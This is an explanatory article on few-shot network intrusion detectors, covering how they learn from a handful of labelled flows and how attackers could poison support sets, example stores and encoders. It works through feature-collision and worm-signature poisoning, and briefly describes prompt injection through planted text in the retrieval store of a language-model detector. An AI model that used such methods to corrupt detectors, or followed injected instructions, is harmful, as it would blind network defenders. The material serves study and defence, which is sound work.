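# Few-shot learning in intrusion detection: how little data an attacker needs to mislead a detector

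## How few-shot intrusion detectors work and where an attacker can reach them

Few-shot intrusion detection uses a model to recognise attacks on a computer network from only a handful of labelled examples of each attack. It applies few-shot learning, a branch of machine learning in which a model learns new classes from very few examples, usually after training on other data. A network intrusion detection system is software that sorts network traffic into ordinary activity and attacks, and alerts the analysts of a security operations centre when it finds an attack. Some systems only label traffic "benign" or "malicious", while others also name the type of attack.

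Many of these detectors work on flows. A flow is a summary record of one network connection that gives its duration, its protocol, and the number of packets and bytes sent each way. Rehman, Shah and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Flows to Words* that detectors increasingly rely on such measurements because encryption hides the content of much traffic.

Older kinds of detector all struggle with new attacks. In a signature-based system, experts write rules that match known attacks. Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Network Intrusion Detection Using Online Triplet Mining*, describe such rules as highly precise but doubt that experts can write them fast enough. A supervised detector learns from a large labelled dataset instead, so it is of little use against a class of attack until someone has recorded and labelled many examples. Anomaly detectors learn only what benign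 traffic looks like and flag whatever deviates. They need no attack examples, but Wilkie and colleagues judge that they raise too many false alarms for practical use. Their alarms also don't identify the attack. A network is therefore exposed from the day a new attack appears until the defenders have enough examples to retrain, and few-shot methods are meant to shorten that period.

Labelled examples are scarce partly because attacks are rare compared with other network traffic. Apurba, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection*, used a public dataset of about 3.5 million flows, of which 97.5% are benign and only 246 come from worms. Labelling also takes expertise and time. *Reducing the Cost of Training Security Classifier (via Optimized Semi-Supervised Learning)* (2022) warns that someone without knowledge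 of intrusion detection or malware can hardly guarantee a correct label. *Towards a better labeling process for network security datasets* (2023) estimates that labelling a dataset takes at least as long as generating it.

### A task of twenty-five flows

Suppose a company wants its detector to distinguish benign traffic from port scans, password guessing, denial-of-service floods and botnet traffic. Its analysts supply five labelled flows for each of the five classes. These 25 flows are the support set, the examples from which the detector learns the classes. Each unlabelled flow it must then classify is a query.

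Researchers call this a 5-way 5-shot task. An N-way K-shot task has N classes and K labelled examples of each, N × K in all. Roszeitis, Jüttner and Buchmann (2026), in *Few-Shot Learning for Network Intrusion Detection*, reviewed 21 studies from 2022 to 2026. In those studies, K ranged from one to twenty and was most often five, while N was usually between five and eight.

Twenty-five flows are too few to train a neural network from scratch, so few-shot detectors rely mostly on a pretrained encoder, which turns each traffic record into a list of numbers called an embedding. A good encoder gives similar embeddings to flows of the same kind, including kinds absent from its training data. The support set of 25 flows is then used to determine which regions of the embedding space belong to which class. Methods for doing this differ in how much of the model the support set can change.

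### Prototypical networks

The simplest method is to take averages. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, proposed running each support example through the encoder and averaging the embeddings class by class. The average is the prototype of the class:

$$c_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{(x_i,\,y_i)\in S_k} f_\phi(x_i)$$

Here $S_k$ is the set of support examples with label $k$, $x_i$ stands for the features of one example, $y_i$ for its label, and $f_\phi$ is the encoder with its parameters $\phi$. In the company's task $|S_k|$ is 5, so each flow supplies a fifth of its class's prototype, and a bad flow supplies a fifth like any other. A query $x$ goes to the class with the nearest prototype:

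$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_k \; d\big(f_\phi(x),\, c_k\big)$$

The distance $d$ is usually the squared Euclidean distance, which Snell and colleagues found worked much better than cosine distance. To get probabilities, they compute $\exp(-d)$ for each class and scale the results to sum to one.

The encoder learns its parameters $\phi$ beforehand, in training rounds called episodes. In each episode, the training procedure samples some classes from old data, draws a small support set and some queries from them, computes the class prototypes, and adjusts $\phi$ to move the queries closer to the prototypes of their own classes. After training, $\phi$ stays fixed, and the detector learns a new attack by computing one more prototype, the average of that attack's encoded support examples.

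Snell and colleagues tested the method on images. In *PTN-IDS*, Niknami, Mahzoon and Wu applied it to network flows, keeping the attack types used in the training phase separate from those the detector had to learn afterwards. In *Learning in Multiple Spaces*, Martinez-Lopez, Santana and Rahouti (2025) keep the prototypes but measure closeness with a weighted mix of four distances. Wilkie and colleagues drop the prototypes and classify a query by its nearest labelled examples. They also train the encoder on the scarce attack examples, as few as ten per class, so in their design a labelled flow affects the embeddings as well as the final decision.

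### MAML

Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) uses the support set to change the model's parameters. Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced it in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017). It consists of two nested procedures, which *How to train your MAML* (2018) calls the inner loop and the outer loop.

The inner loop is ordinary training cut very short. It starts from parameters $\theta$, computes the loss $\mathcal{L}_S$ (a measure of error) on the support set, and takes one step, or a few, in the direction that reduces it:

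$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_S(\theta)$$

The step size is $\alpha$. The outer loop runs only during pretraining, over many practice tasks. For each task $i$ it takes the adapted parameters $\theta'_i$, measures their loss $\mathcal{L}_{Q_i}$ on further examples from the same task, and moves the starting point $\theta$ so that this loss would have been lower:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}_{Q_i}(\theta'_i)$$

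After enough rounds, a step or two from $\theta$ is enough to learn a new task. When the company's 25 flows arrive, only the inner loop runs.

MAML's adaptation step can change every parameter, including the encoder's, so the support flows can alter the embedding of every later query. Finn and colleagues aimed to make the loss on new tasks highly sensitive to the parameters, so that small changes bring large improvements. This sensitivity helps a defender when the support examples are sound, but corrupted examples go through the same update. Finn and colleagues ran their classification experiments on images. In the review by Roszeitis and colleagues, four of the 21 intrusion-detection studies used MAML.

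### A classifier on a frozen encoder

A third method leaves the encoder unchanged and trains a small classifier, the head, on its output. *SEROA* (2026), a study of encrypted-traffic classification, calls this frozen fine-tuning. Unfrozen fine-tuning updates the encoder and the head together. According to *SEROA*, the unfrozen version is usually more accurate in offline tests, but it is less stable and generalises less well.

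The company computes 25 embeddings once and adjusts the head until it classifies them correctly. The result can closely resemble a prototypical network. Snell and colleagues show that with squared Euclidean distance, the nearest-prototype rule is a linear classifier with weights $2c_k$ and offset $-c_k^\top c_k$ for class $k$. A linear head has the same form but gets its weights by gradient descent instead of by averaging embeddings.

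The result then depends on the encoder, whose quality can vary a lot between tasks. In tests reported in *netFound* (2023), an encoder called Pcap-Encoder scored 0.23 frozen and 0.87 unfrozen on one traffic benchmark, and close to 1.0 either way on another. A few labelled examples can also make an encoder usable on a network it wasn't trained on. *The Split Protocol Decides the Result* (2026) applied a frozen encoder from one network to another and averaged labelled flows from the second network into prototypes. Five flows per class gave a macro-F1 of 0.676, 91% of the value at a hundred flows. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class. F1 combines precision, the share of a class's predictions that are right, with recall, the share of its members that the model correctly identifies. The test covered types of traffic rather than attacks, but it illustrates how much five flows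 per class can determine a classifier's output.

An encoder that is frozen while the classifier is trained may have learned from the same labelled examples earlier, so each system needs to be checked. In *Few Edges Are Enough*, Bilot, El Madhoun and colleagues (2025) represent a network as a graph, with hosts as nodes and flows as edges. They use a few labelled attack flows while training the encoder, to push the embeddings of attacks away from those of other traffic, and then train a two-layer classifier separately on the embeddings of the same flows. A wrong label would therefore damage both the encoder and the classifier.

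### Examples in a language model's prompt

The fourth method changes no parameters at all. An operator writes the labelled flows out as text, places them in the prompt of a large language model, appends the query and asks for a verdict. Zhang, Bin Sediq and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models in Wireless Application Design*, did this with GPT-4 and put it as follows:

$$y^* = \arg\max_y \; P\big(y \mid (x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n),\, x;\; \Theta\big)$$

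The model picks the most probable answer $y$ given the $n$ labelled examples and the query $x$, without changing its pretrained parameters $\Theta$. Rehman and colleagues turn each flow into a short record of rounded values, such as duration and packet rate, preceded by yes-or-no flags for suspicious patterns. *Jev-IDS* (2026) notes that, unlike in conventional training, the examples come with each request and do not update the model.

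Zhang and colleagues counted this as a security advantage, arguing that a pretrained model has no training phase for an attacker to disrupt. That is true only of the operator's own training. The examples in the prompt serve the same purpose as training data in other detectors, so anyone who can alter them can alter the detector's verdict.

A prompt has limited room, so larger systems keep their examples in a searchable store and fetch the relevant ones for each query, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. In Apurba and colleagues' detector, software reduces a flow to 77 numbers and describes them in words. The system then finds the stored flows with the most similar descriptions and gives them, with their labels, to a language model along with the query. Each query therefore gets its own small support set, and no analyst has reviewed that particular combination of examples.

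### Where an attacker can reach the detector

An attacker can try to influence the encoder's training data, the support set, the example store or the query, and needs different knowledge for each. In a white-box attack, the attacker computes the attack on the target model itself and so needs its parameters. A transfer attack requires less knowledge of the target because the attacker computes it on a substitute model and hopes it also works on the target. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe the outputs.

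The encoder's training data are the furthest from the final decision and the largest in volume. In the pipeline that *SEROA* describes, a network operator collects this traffic from past operations, so anyone whose traffic crossed the network has contributed to it, though few would have contributed a noticeable share. An attacker could more efficiently publish a tampered encoder for others to download, since few-shot learning encourages the reuse of encoders that someone else trained. Attackers at this stage don't need control over the company's labels, but they have to guess what the later support set will contain. Whatever they plant stays in place if the encoder is frozen, but MAML's inner loop or fine-tuning the encoder might disturb it.

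The support set is tiny by comparison, and attackers generate all of its malicious examples. When analysts label five flows from a new botnet, they are labelling traffic that the botnet's operator produced. If those first flows are untypical of the ones that follow, the analysts have five correctly labelled examples that don't represent the botnet's later traffic. Honeypots, which are decoy machines that defenders expose to record attacks, have the same weakness, because an attacker who recognises the decoy can choose what it records. Neither method requires a break-in. This argument is based on how defenders collect examples, and it shows only that attackers could mislead a detector this way, not that they do.

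When many sources contribute candidate flows, the attacker's main difficulty is getting into the sample. If an attacker produced a share $q$ of the candidate flows and the analysts drew five at random, the chance that at least one of the five is the attacker's would be $1-(1-q)^5$. That is about 5% when $q$ is 0.01 and 41% when $q$ is 0.1. If only one group uses an attack, all the candidate flows come from that group, so $q$ is 1. The benign examples are harder to reach, because the attacker would need either write access to the labels or a machine inside the network whose traffic passes for normal. To choose the most damaging flows, the attacker would also want the encoder or a good substitute for it, but a cruder attempt needs only a rough idea of which features the detector measures.

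Checking the labels offers limited protection. *Towards a better labeling process for network security datasets* observes that a label applies to a whole flow and doesn't specify which part is benign or malicious, or why. A flow can therefore be correctly labeled and still contain a feature that the attacker added.

Of the access points, the example store has the most explicit account of who could write to it. Apurba and colleagues say an attacker could do so through external threat-intelligence feeds (streams of attack data that organisations share), knowledge bases shared by several security centres, and automated pipelines that add detail to records. Their black-box attacker can insert between 1% and 30% of the store's documents. They regard 1 to 5% as roughly what a partly compromised feed would allow, or 20 to 100 documents in a store of 2,000. They include 30% as a stress test, which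 signed sources and human review would normally prevent, and concede that one or two documents may be more realistic.

A document has no effect unless the search retrieves it. To get a document retrieved, an attacker can copy a genuine attack flow and change only its label to benign. Its description still matches, so it ranks high whenever a similar attack comes in. An attacker can also use prompt injection, which means planting text in a stored document that the language model treats as an instruction. This relies on the model's tendency to follow commands, so it is possible only where a language model makes the decision.

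Anyone who can send traffic to the network can supply a query, but the attack still has to work. A flood, for example, needs volume. The attacker also only partly controls the flow record, because it counts the bytes that the victim sends back. Queries offer little room for injected instructions when their text consists of rounded numbers and computed flags, as in the format of Rehman and colleagues. An attacker can use trial and error if they can see whether the detector raises an alarm. Otherwise, they must rely on transfer from a substitute model.

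### What the attacker wants

Poisoning means corrupting the data a detector learns from. In clean-label poisoning, every corrupted example still carries a correct label, as with the botnet operator's untypical flows. A backdoor is a learned rule that makes the detector err only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, is present. Attackers usually plant backdoors by poisoning, and an ordinary test will not find them because its traffic lacks the trigger. In evasion, the attacker leaves the detector unchanged and alters an item at test time so that the detector misclassifies it.

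Researchers conventionally place poisoning at training time and evasion at test time. This distinction is less clear for prompted detectors, because a corrupted document can enter the decision during classification. The definition by the US standards institute NIST, which Apurba and colleagues cite, allows for this by counting crafted samples in "training or inference data" as poisoning. In practice, poisoning differs from evasion in that the attacker changes the examples the detector uses to judge other queries as well, rather than just the attacker's own query.

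The poison count is the number of corrupted examples in an attack, and the poison share is that number as a fraction of the data the detector learns from. One corrupted flow in the company's support set is a poison share of 4%, or 20% of its class. One corrupted flow would be about 0.00004% of the 2.8 million flows on which Apurba and colleagues trained their conventional detectors, before they added synthetic flows. "5% poisoning" can therefore mean one or two flows in the support set or well over a hundred thousand in the larger dataset.

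Attackers also differ in how much they want to disrupt the detector. Some want a single intrusion to pass unseen while everything else works as before, because a visible failure invites an investigation. Others want to make the detector useless, either by having it miss attacks in general or by having it raise so many false alarms that analysts stop reading them. Causing that many false alarms may take only a small shift in the detector's behavior, since on a network with a million flows a day, a false-positive rate of 1% already means about 10,000 alarms.

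The two aims need different measurements. The natural measure for a targeted attack is its success rate, the fraction of attempts that produce the error the attacker wants. Macro-F1 is better for measuring general damage, because it gives rare classes as much weight as common ones. Accuracy can stay high even when a detector misses every attack. On the dataset of Apurba and colleagues, a detector that labels all traffic benign is 97.5% accurate, but its macro-F1 is about 0.10. However, macro-F1 barely changes if a backdoor lets through only one intruder's traffic.

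## How far one bad example moves a detector: a worked calculation

Each prototype in a prototypical network is an average, so the effect of a corrupted support example is simple to calculate. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose the encoder turns each flow into a single number (a real one would produce dozens or hundreds) and there are only two classes, benign and attack. The five benign support flows all have the embedding 0 and the five attack flows all have the embedding 10, so the prototypes are 0 and 10 and the boundary is halfway between them, at 5. A new attack flow at 7 is closer to 10 than to 0, so the detector catches it.

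### Wrong labels and extreme examples

Suppose an attacker manages to replace one benign example with an attack flow at 10 that carries the label "benign". One of the five values is now 10, so the benign prototype rises from 0 to 2 and the boundary moves to 6. The detector still catches the flow at 7. A second replacement moves the prototype to 4 and the boundary to 7, which leaves the flow exactly on the boundary. A third moves the boundary to 8, and the detector takes the flow for benign traffic. With $m$ mislabelled flows among $K$ benign examples, the boundary is at

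$$b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{10m}{K} + 10\right) = 5 + 5\,\frac{m}{K}$$

so it passes 7 once $m/K$ exceeds 0.4.

Labels can also be wrong by accident. In *Few-shot Learning with Noisy Labels*, Liang, Rangrej and colleagues (2022) studied ordinary labelling mistakes in images. They gave a prototypical network ten examples for each of five classes, mislabelled a growing number of them, and compared its accuracy with that of the same network after removing the mislabelled images. The gap widened as the mistakes increased. The mislabelled images therefore did more harm than just losing correct ones, because they pulled each class's average away from its true centre.

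An attacker can also get the flow at 7 past the detector without any false label. Take the original ten flows again and replace one attack example with another genuine attack flow, but one with an embedding of 35. The attack prototype is now (10 + 10 + 10 + 10 + 35)/5 = 15, the boundary is 7.5, and the detector misses the flow at 7. This one example does more than two mislabelled ones because it lies 25 away from the value it replaces, while each mislabelled flow lies only 10 away. If a share $s$ of the attack examples lies at the value $e$, the boundary is at

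$$b = 5 + \frac{s\,(e-10)}{2}$$

and for $e = 35$ it passes 7 once $s$ exceeds 0.16.

In both cases the detector still catches typical attack flows at 10 and lets through benign traffic at 0, so an analyst who tests it on such flows will find nothing wrong. The detector misses only the less typical attacks, those between 5 and the new boundary.

### Poison count and poison share

Both thresholds are shares of a class, and neither depends on how many examples the class has. The number of corrupted examples that an attacker needs does depend on it:

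| Examples per class | Mislabelled benign examples needed | Extreme attack examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 20 | 9 | 4 |
| 100 | 41 | 17 |
| 5,000 | 2,001 | 801 |

To mislead a detector that averages its examples, an attacker must poison the same share of a class regardless of its size, apart from rounding. That share is more than 40% for mislabelled flows and more than 16% for extreme ones. As the class shrinks, the number of poisoned flows needed falls from thousands to a few. With five examples per class, one extreme flow is enough, because it makes up 20% of the class.

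If corrupting each example takes the attacker some effort, such as altering a label in a database, the number of corrupted examples is the better measure of difficulty, and the small support set is far easier to attack. If the attacker instead supplies a fixed proportion of the candidate flows, the boundary shifts by the same amount on average for both sizes, but the shift varies much more by chance in the small set. Suppose 10% of the candidate attack flows are extreme, with a value of 35, and the analysts draw their examples at random. A sample of 5,000 will contain about 500 extreme flows, and the chance of more than 800 is negligible. A sample of five has the 41% chance given earlier of containing at least one, and one is enough. At 30%, the large sample almost certainly fails, while the small one avoids failure about one time in six.

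Intrusion detectors used averaging before they used prototypical networks. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analysed a detector that averages $n$ data points of benign traffic and flags anything further from the average than a fixed radius. Because the detector keeps updating, an attacker can send points that it accepts as benign, and each can move the average towards a planned attack by at most $1/n$ of a radius. After $i$ points the average has moved by up to $i/n$ radii. If the attacker controls only a share $\nu$ of the incoming traffic, the benign remainder pulls the average back. As long as the detector keeps accepting that benign traffic, the expected shift never exceeds $\nu/(1-\nu)$ radii, however long the attack lasts. For an attacker with 5% of the traffic, this limit is about a twentieth of a radius, whatever $n$ is.

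Kloft and Laskov also tested the attack on recorded web requests, using 250 requests as training data and attacks from 20 classes. Their attacker knew the training data and controlled everything that arrived afterwards. Depending on the attack, the attacker had to overwrite between 0 and 35% of the 250 points, or at most about 88 requests, before the detector accepted the attack as benign. The radius limited how far out each of these points could lie. A support set may have no such limit, since an analyst who labels five attack flows has little reason to reject one for being unusual.

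### Other ways of using the examples

The threshold of 16% depends on the value 35. If embeddings can be arbitrarily large, even one example among 5,000 would be enough, provided it lay above 20,010. A detector can prevent this by normalising its embeddings, that is, rescaling each to length one. Two such embeddings are never more than 2 apart, so replacing one example in five shifts the prototype by at most 0.4. Cosine similarity has a related effect because it compares only the directions of two embeddings, and Liang and colleagues note that it is less sensitive to their size. This protection may reduce accuracy, given that Snell and colleagues got better results with Euclidean distance. It also doesn't protect against mislabelled flows, whose embeddings are ordinary. Kloft and Laskov normalised their web requests because detection was poor otherwise, and their attacks still succeeded.

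Replacing the mean with a median helps against both kinds of bad example. The median of 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10 is 0, and the median of 10, 10, 10, 10 and 35 is 10, so the boundary stays at 5. Each mislabelled flow shifts the mean gradually, but a third would move the benign median from 0 straight to 10, the same as the attack median, and the detector could no longer tell the classes apart.

Embeddings with many dimensions have no single middle value, so Liang and colleagues use the point with the smallest total distance to all the examples. They also tried a weighted average in which examples that resemble the rest of their class count for more. *FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024) instead discards the most extreme distances and certifies how many bad examples the result can withstand. All these methods assume that most of the examples are sound, so they offer no protection against a botnet operator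 who supplies five atypical flows.

Wilkie and colleagues' intrusion detector uses a nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a query the label of the closest example. The extreme flow at 35 has no effect on this rule, since four other attack examples remain at 10. But one flow at 7 labelled "benign" is enough to change the verdict on a query at 7, even with 5,000 examples per class, as long as no attack example is equally close. With an average, the share of bad examples needed stays the same, so the number needed grows with the dataset. The bad example affects only nearby queries, because flows above 8.5 are still closer to the attack examples at 10. A real dataset of 5,000 attacks would probably include some near the target, which would narrow the range of queries affected. A vote among the five nearest examples would raise the number of bad examples needed to three.

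With only one example per class, these differences disappear because the mean and the median both equal that example. Snell and colleagues point out that prototypical networks also become equivalent here to matching networks, which weight the labelled examples by their closeness to the query. One bad example then defines its whole class under any of these rules.

### Feature collision

To fool the nearest-neighbour rule, the attacker needed a flow at 7 with the label "benign". If the label has to be correct, this is harder, because in the illustration benign flows have embeddings near 0. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, solved the equivalent problem for images with a method called feature collision. The attacker picks a target $t$ that the classifier should get wrong, and an ordinary example $b$ from the class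 that the classifier should mistake it for. The attacker then searches for an input $p$ that resembles $b$ but has nearly the same embedding as $t$:

$$p = \arg\min_x \; \lVert f_\phi(x) - f_\phi(t)\rVert^2 + \beta\,\lVert x - b\rVert^2$$

The first term is the distance to the target in the embedding, the second is the amount of change to $b$, and $\beta$ balances the two. A person who looks at $p$ sees an example of $b$'s class and labels it correctly. Training then shifts the classifier's boundary to put $p$ on the side of its label, and the target ends up on that side too, without the attacker having to alter it.

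Shafahi and colleagues froze an image encoder and trained only a final layer to tell dogs from fish, using 1,800 clean images and one poisoned image. They did this for 1,099 different targets, and the attack succeeded every time. Test accuracy fell from 99.5% by an average of only 0.2 percentage points. The poisoned image made up less than 0.06% of the training set, so the 16% and 40% thresholds for averaging don't apply to a trained classifier.

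Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the final layer having 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training examples, which let it fit every example, however odd. They add that attackers can't generally expect a success rate of 100%. A final layer trained on 25 support flows would also have more weights than examples if its embedding had more than 25 numbers, and even the small encoder that Snell and colleagues used for handwritten characters produces 64. That makes few-shot detectors with a trained final layer look vulnerable, but Shafahi and colleagues tested neither support sets nor network traffic.

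Prototypes are less vulnerable to this method. In the illustration, one benign example at 7 raises the benign prototype only to 1.4 and the boundary to 5.7, so the attacker would need three such examples to get the target past the detector. Retraining the encoder also made the attack harder. When Shafahi and colleagues retrained all of a network's layers, a single poisoned image failed because the earlier layers changed and moved it back among the other images of its class. About 50 poisoned images, each with a faint overlay of the target, succeeded roughly 60% of the time for one pair of classes. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) describes how several poisoned examples can surround a target in the embedding, so that the boundary has to go around all of them.

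The attacker must also be able to compute embeddings. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) calls feature collision reliable in the white-box setting but treats differences between encoders as an obstacle, since inputs that collide in one encoder may not collide in another. Network traffic is also harder to alter than images, because a flow record must come from traffic that a network could carry, while pixels can be changed almost freely. Kloft and Laskov faced a similar problem with web requests. Not every point in their feature space corresponds to a possible request, and finding the best match for a given point is NP-hard. They had to use approximations, and the average moved only about half as fast as their simplest model predicted.

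### The worm-signature attacks of 2006

Long before anyone built few-shot intrusion detectors, researchers had shown that correctly labelled examples can mislead a security system. In *Paragraph*, Newsome, Karp and Song (2006) attacked systems that automatically write signatures for internet worms, which are programs that copy themselves between machines. Such a system collects samples of a worm's traffic and looks for byte strings that the samples share. They mainly studied Polygraph, one version of which puts every string found in all the samples into the signature and blocks only traffic that contains all of these strings.

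The worm's author controls what the samples contain. If many copies of the worm include irrelevant strings, some of these strings end up in the signature, and later copies that lack them get through. Every sample is real worm traffic with a correct label, like the attack flow at 35. If each copy contains each of $\alpha$ irrelevant strings with probability $p$, then on average $\alpha p^s$ of them appear in all $s$ samples, and Newsome and colleagues put the expected share of later copies that the signature misses at

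$$F(s) = 1 - p^{\,\alpha p^{s}}$$

For 400 strings and a probability of 0.995, the formula gives 86% after five samples, 70% after 100 and about 1% after 1,000. Their measurements with a real exploit agreed with it. A small number of samples helps the attacker here too, but for a different reason than with prototypes. A single sample without the irrelevant strings would remove all of them from the signature, whereas good examples only dilute a bad one in a prototype's average.

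Newsome and colleagues also modelled a worm outbreak among a million vulnerable machines. Without the attack, the worm infected 4,990 of them before the system had the five samples it needed for a correct signature. When the worm's author removed one irrelevant string each time the signature caught up, the worm infected 330,000. They assumed each new signature reached every machine instantly, which favoured the defenders.

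After 100 samples, Polygraph missed 70% of the worm's copies, while a system called Hamsa missed only 5%. Another version of Polygraph, which added up evidence from many strings instead of requiring all of them, resisted this attack but failed against one that used strings found in some benign traffic. It could then catch the worm only by also blocking that benign traffic, and more samples would not have helped.

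In the same year, Perdisci and colleagues attacked Polygraph with non-worm traffic that the system labelled as worm traffic. Attackers could already use both misleading labels and misleading examples against systems that learned from network traffic. Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008) examined the limits of this whole family of signature learners in *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries*. In *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners*, Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner (2022) cite Newsome and colleagues' work as an early example of poisoning and apply the idea to the support sets of few-shot image classifiers.

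## What has gone wrong in few-shot intrusion detectors

Few-shot intrusion detectors make mistakes even when nobody has tampered with their examples. A small support set can miss much of an attack's variety, and an encoder trained on one network may work badly on another. Researchers have measured these failures more often than poisoning. An attacker can cause some of them on purpose, and a defender has to tell the accidental ones from an attack.

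### Why the published scores are hard to compare

Roszeitis and colleagues started their review with 1,358 records from three research databases. A keyword filter left 162, and removing duplicates left 124. They kept only papers from well-cited journals and well-ranked conferences, which left 34, and dropped another 13 after checking them by hand. One researcher did all the screening. The review uses the scores that the 21 remaining studies reported for themselves, and most of those studies provide no source code that would let others check the scores.

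Twelve of the fifteen studies that report an F1 score reach at least 0.9 on some dataset, but scores vary widely even on the same data. Eleven studies used CIC-IDS2017, a public dataset of benign and attack traffic recorded on a test network. Six of them report F1 on it, with values from 0.673 to 0.995.

The 0.995 comes from Tong and Zhang's detector, but they don't state K, the number of examples per class, so a reader can't tell how few it needed. The 0.673 comes from Martinez-Lopez and colleagues, who used only two examples per class, according to the review. Three studies with a stated K of five have much closer scores, at 0.883, 0.922 and 0.929, but even they tested different tasks. The one with 0.929 had twelve classes, and the other two had at most five. Four or five of the 21 studies don't state K (the review gives both counts).

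A detector's score also depends on the metric. Martinez-Lopez and colleagues' detector had an F1 of 0.673 but a balanced accuracy of 0.880 on the same data. Balanced accuracy averages the share of each class that the detector identifies correctly. F1 also falls when the detector wrongly assigns other traffic to a class, so false alarms may account for much of the difference.

The same detector can score very differently on different datasets. FS3, by Dina and colleagues, had an F1 of 0.980 on a dataset with two classes, but 0.701 and 0.596 on two datasets with five classes each. More classes give a detector more ways to misclassify traffic, though the traffic also differed between the datasets.

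None of the 21 studies trained a detector on one dataset and tested it on another. The encoder is therefore tested on a network it has already seen, even though the attack types may be new to it. It can learn peculiarities of that network, such as how quickly its servers respond, and its score will then overstate how well it would do on any other network. Roszeitis and colleagues conclude that generalisation across datasets is essentially untested. A company that installs one of these detectors therefore doesn't know what score to expect on its own traffic, so it is harder to notice when a corrupted support set has lowered that score.

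### A comparison on smart-home traffic

Revell, Kang and colleagues (2026) removed some of these differences in *Systematic Evaluation of Few-Shot Learning for Unseen IoT Network Attack Detection* by running several methods on the same tasks. They used traffic from three of the devices in an emulated smart home: a camera, a smart bulb and a Raspberry Pi (a small computer). They classified single packets instead of flows. They used software to describe each packet and the recent traffic around it with 100 numbers, then arranged the numbers as a 10 × 10 image because the encoders were designed for images.

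The study compared prototypical networks with two other methods. Relation Networks learn a measure of similarity instead of using a fixed distance. MetaOptNet fits a support vector machine, a classifier that maximises the gap between classes, to the embeddings of the support set. All three were trained on tasks with three classes and tested on tasks with seven, some of them new. K was 3, 5, 7, 10 or 15, and each result is an average over 1,000 test tasks.

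MetaOptNet did best, with a peak macro-F1 between 0.71 and 0.80 depending on the mix of attacks. Prototypical networks scored up to 0.08 lower, and Relation Networks mostly scored between 0.5 and 0.6.

In these tests, the detectors struggled more with a change in the attack's behaviour than with a change of device, although all the devices belonged to the same emulated home. They did worst when the encoder had been trained on simple attacks and the test used more advanced attacks of the same kind. For example, an encoder trained on traffic searching for active machines was tested on traffic identifying the software on them. The detectors did best when the attacks were familiar and only the device was new, with the encoder trained on attacks on the camera and tested on attacks on the bulb. Keeping the natural, very uneven class sizes in the training data changed the scores by only 0.01 to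 0.03.

Larger support sets did not reliably help. MetaOptNet generally improved as K rose, but the effect on the other two methods was weak or inconsistent. For prototypical networks, one possible reason is that the average of five examples is often already close to the average of fifteen.

This affects what a defender gains from labelling more traffic. In the worked example of the previous section, going from five to fifteen examples per class would raise the number of mislabelled flows an attacker needs from three to seven, and the number of extreme ones from one to three. The extra labelling would provide that protection but might not improve accuracy.

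Revell and colleagues also combined the three methods. Averaging their probabilities matched or slightly beat MetaOptNet alone, while a majority vote scored 0.02 to 0.04 below the best results. Revell and colleagues suggest that the methods fail on the same attacks, so a vote can repeat a shared error. The methods also learn from the same support set, so a corrupted example would reach all of them.

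The more accurate detectors were slow. MetaOptNet took over 90 times as long as a prototypical network and processed fewer than 288 packets per second on a workstation with a fast graphics card. Benign traffic in the dataset arrives at 28 packets per second, but the heaviest flood reaches 8,110. The detector could examine less than 4% of the packets during such a flood, so an attacker might hide other traffic in it without corrupting any examples.

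### Which traffic the detectors confused

All the detectors recognised some floods well, with F1 scores above 0.95, because a flood consists of many similar packets in quick succession. Most errors involved quieter attacks and benign traffic. Revell and colleagues examined the errors at fifteen examples per class, the largest support set they tested.

In the test with rare attacks, MetaOptNet misclassified about 25% of benign packets as ARP spoofing, an attack that uses false address messages to divert local traffic through the attacker's machine. Normal traffic in a smart home is varied, and fifteen packets can't represent all of it. At 28 benign packets per second, this error rate would produce seven false alarms per second, or about 600,000 a day. A real system would group many of these alarms, but it would still be unusable. Revell and colleagues suggest giving the benign class a much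 larger support set than the attacks. That should be practical because benign traffic is plentiful, though someone would have to check that it is benign.

The detectors also confused similar attacks. Service detection probes a machine to identify its software, and MetaOptNet misclassified up to 37% of its packets as port scanning. Service detection is also hard to represent in a few examples because a single attack uses several protocols and message types. Five or ten packets may include only some of them, so the detector learns only part of the attack. The botnet operator described earlier would deliberately produce such an unrepresentative sample.

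When the test moved to the smart bulb, the detectors labelled nearly 47% of the ARP spoofing packets aimed at it as ARP spoofing aimed at the camera. Revell and colleagues don't regard this as a failure of detection, because the detectors got the type of attack right and only the device wrong. An analyst would still get a useful alarm, but macro-F1 counts these packets as errors, just as if the detector had called them benign. The score for the new device therefore understates how often the detector would have raised an alarm.

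Of these errors, the confusion between benign traffic and attacks is probably the most useful to an attacker. The worked example had a wide gap between the two classes. If a quarter of benign packets are already on the wrong side of the boundary, the classes overlap, and a small shift of the boundary is likely to reclassify many packets. Analysts who are used to frequent errors are also less likely to suspect tampering when errors increase. Revell and colleagues did not corrupt any examples, so this is an inference from their results.

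### Moving a detector to another network

Some researchers outside the 21 studies in the review have tested few-shot detectors on a different dataset from the one used for training. In *SSL-FSL Framework For Detecting Unseen IoT Attacks Under Limited Labeled Data*, Abualhassan, Al-Awami and Hamdan trained an encoder on Edge-IIoTset, a dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices. They then applied it without fine-tuning to a separate dataset, CICIoT2023, and classified the traffic with prototypes, reaching 69.76% accuracy.

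That figure is for telling 34 classes apart, where random guessing would be right about 3% of the time. Accuracy was much higher with fewer classes:

| Classes to tell apart | Accuracy on CICIoT2023 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 98.12% |
| 3 | 97.75% |
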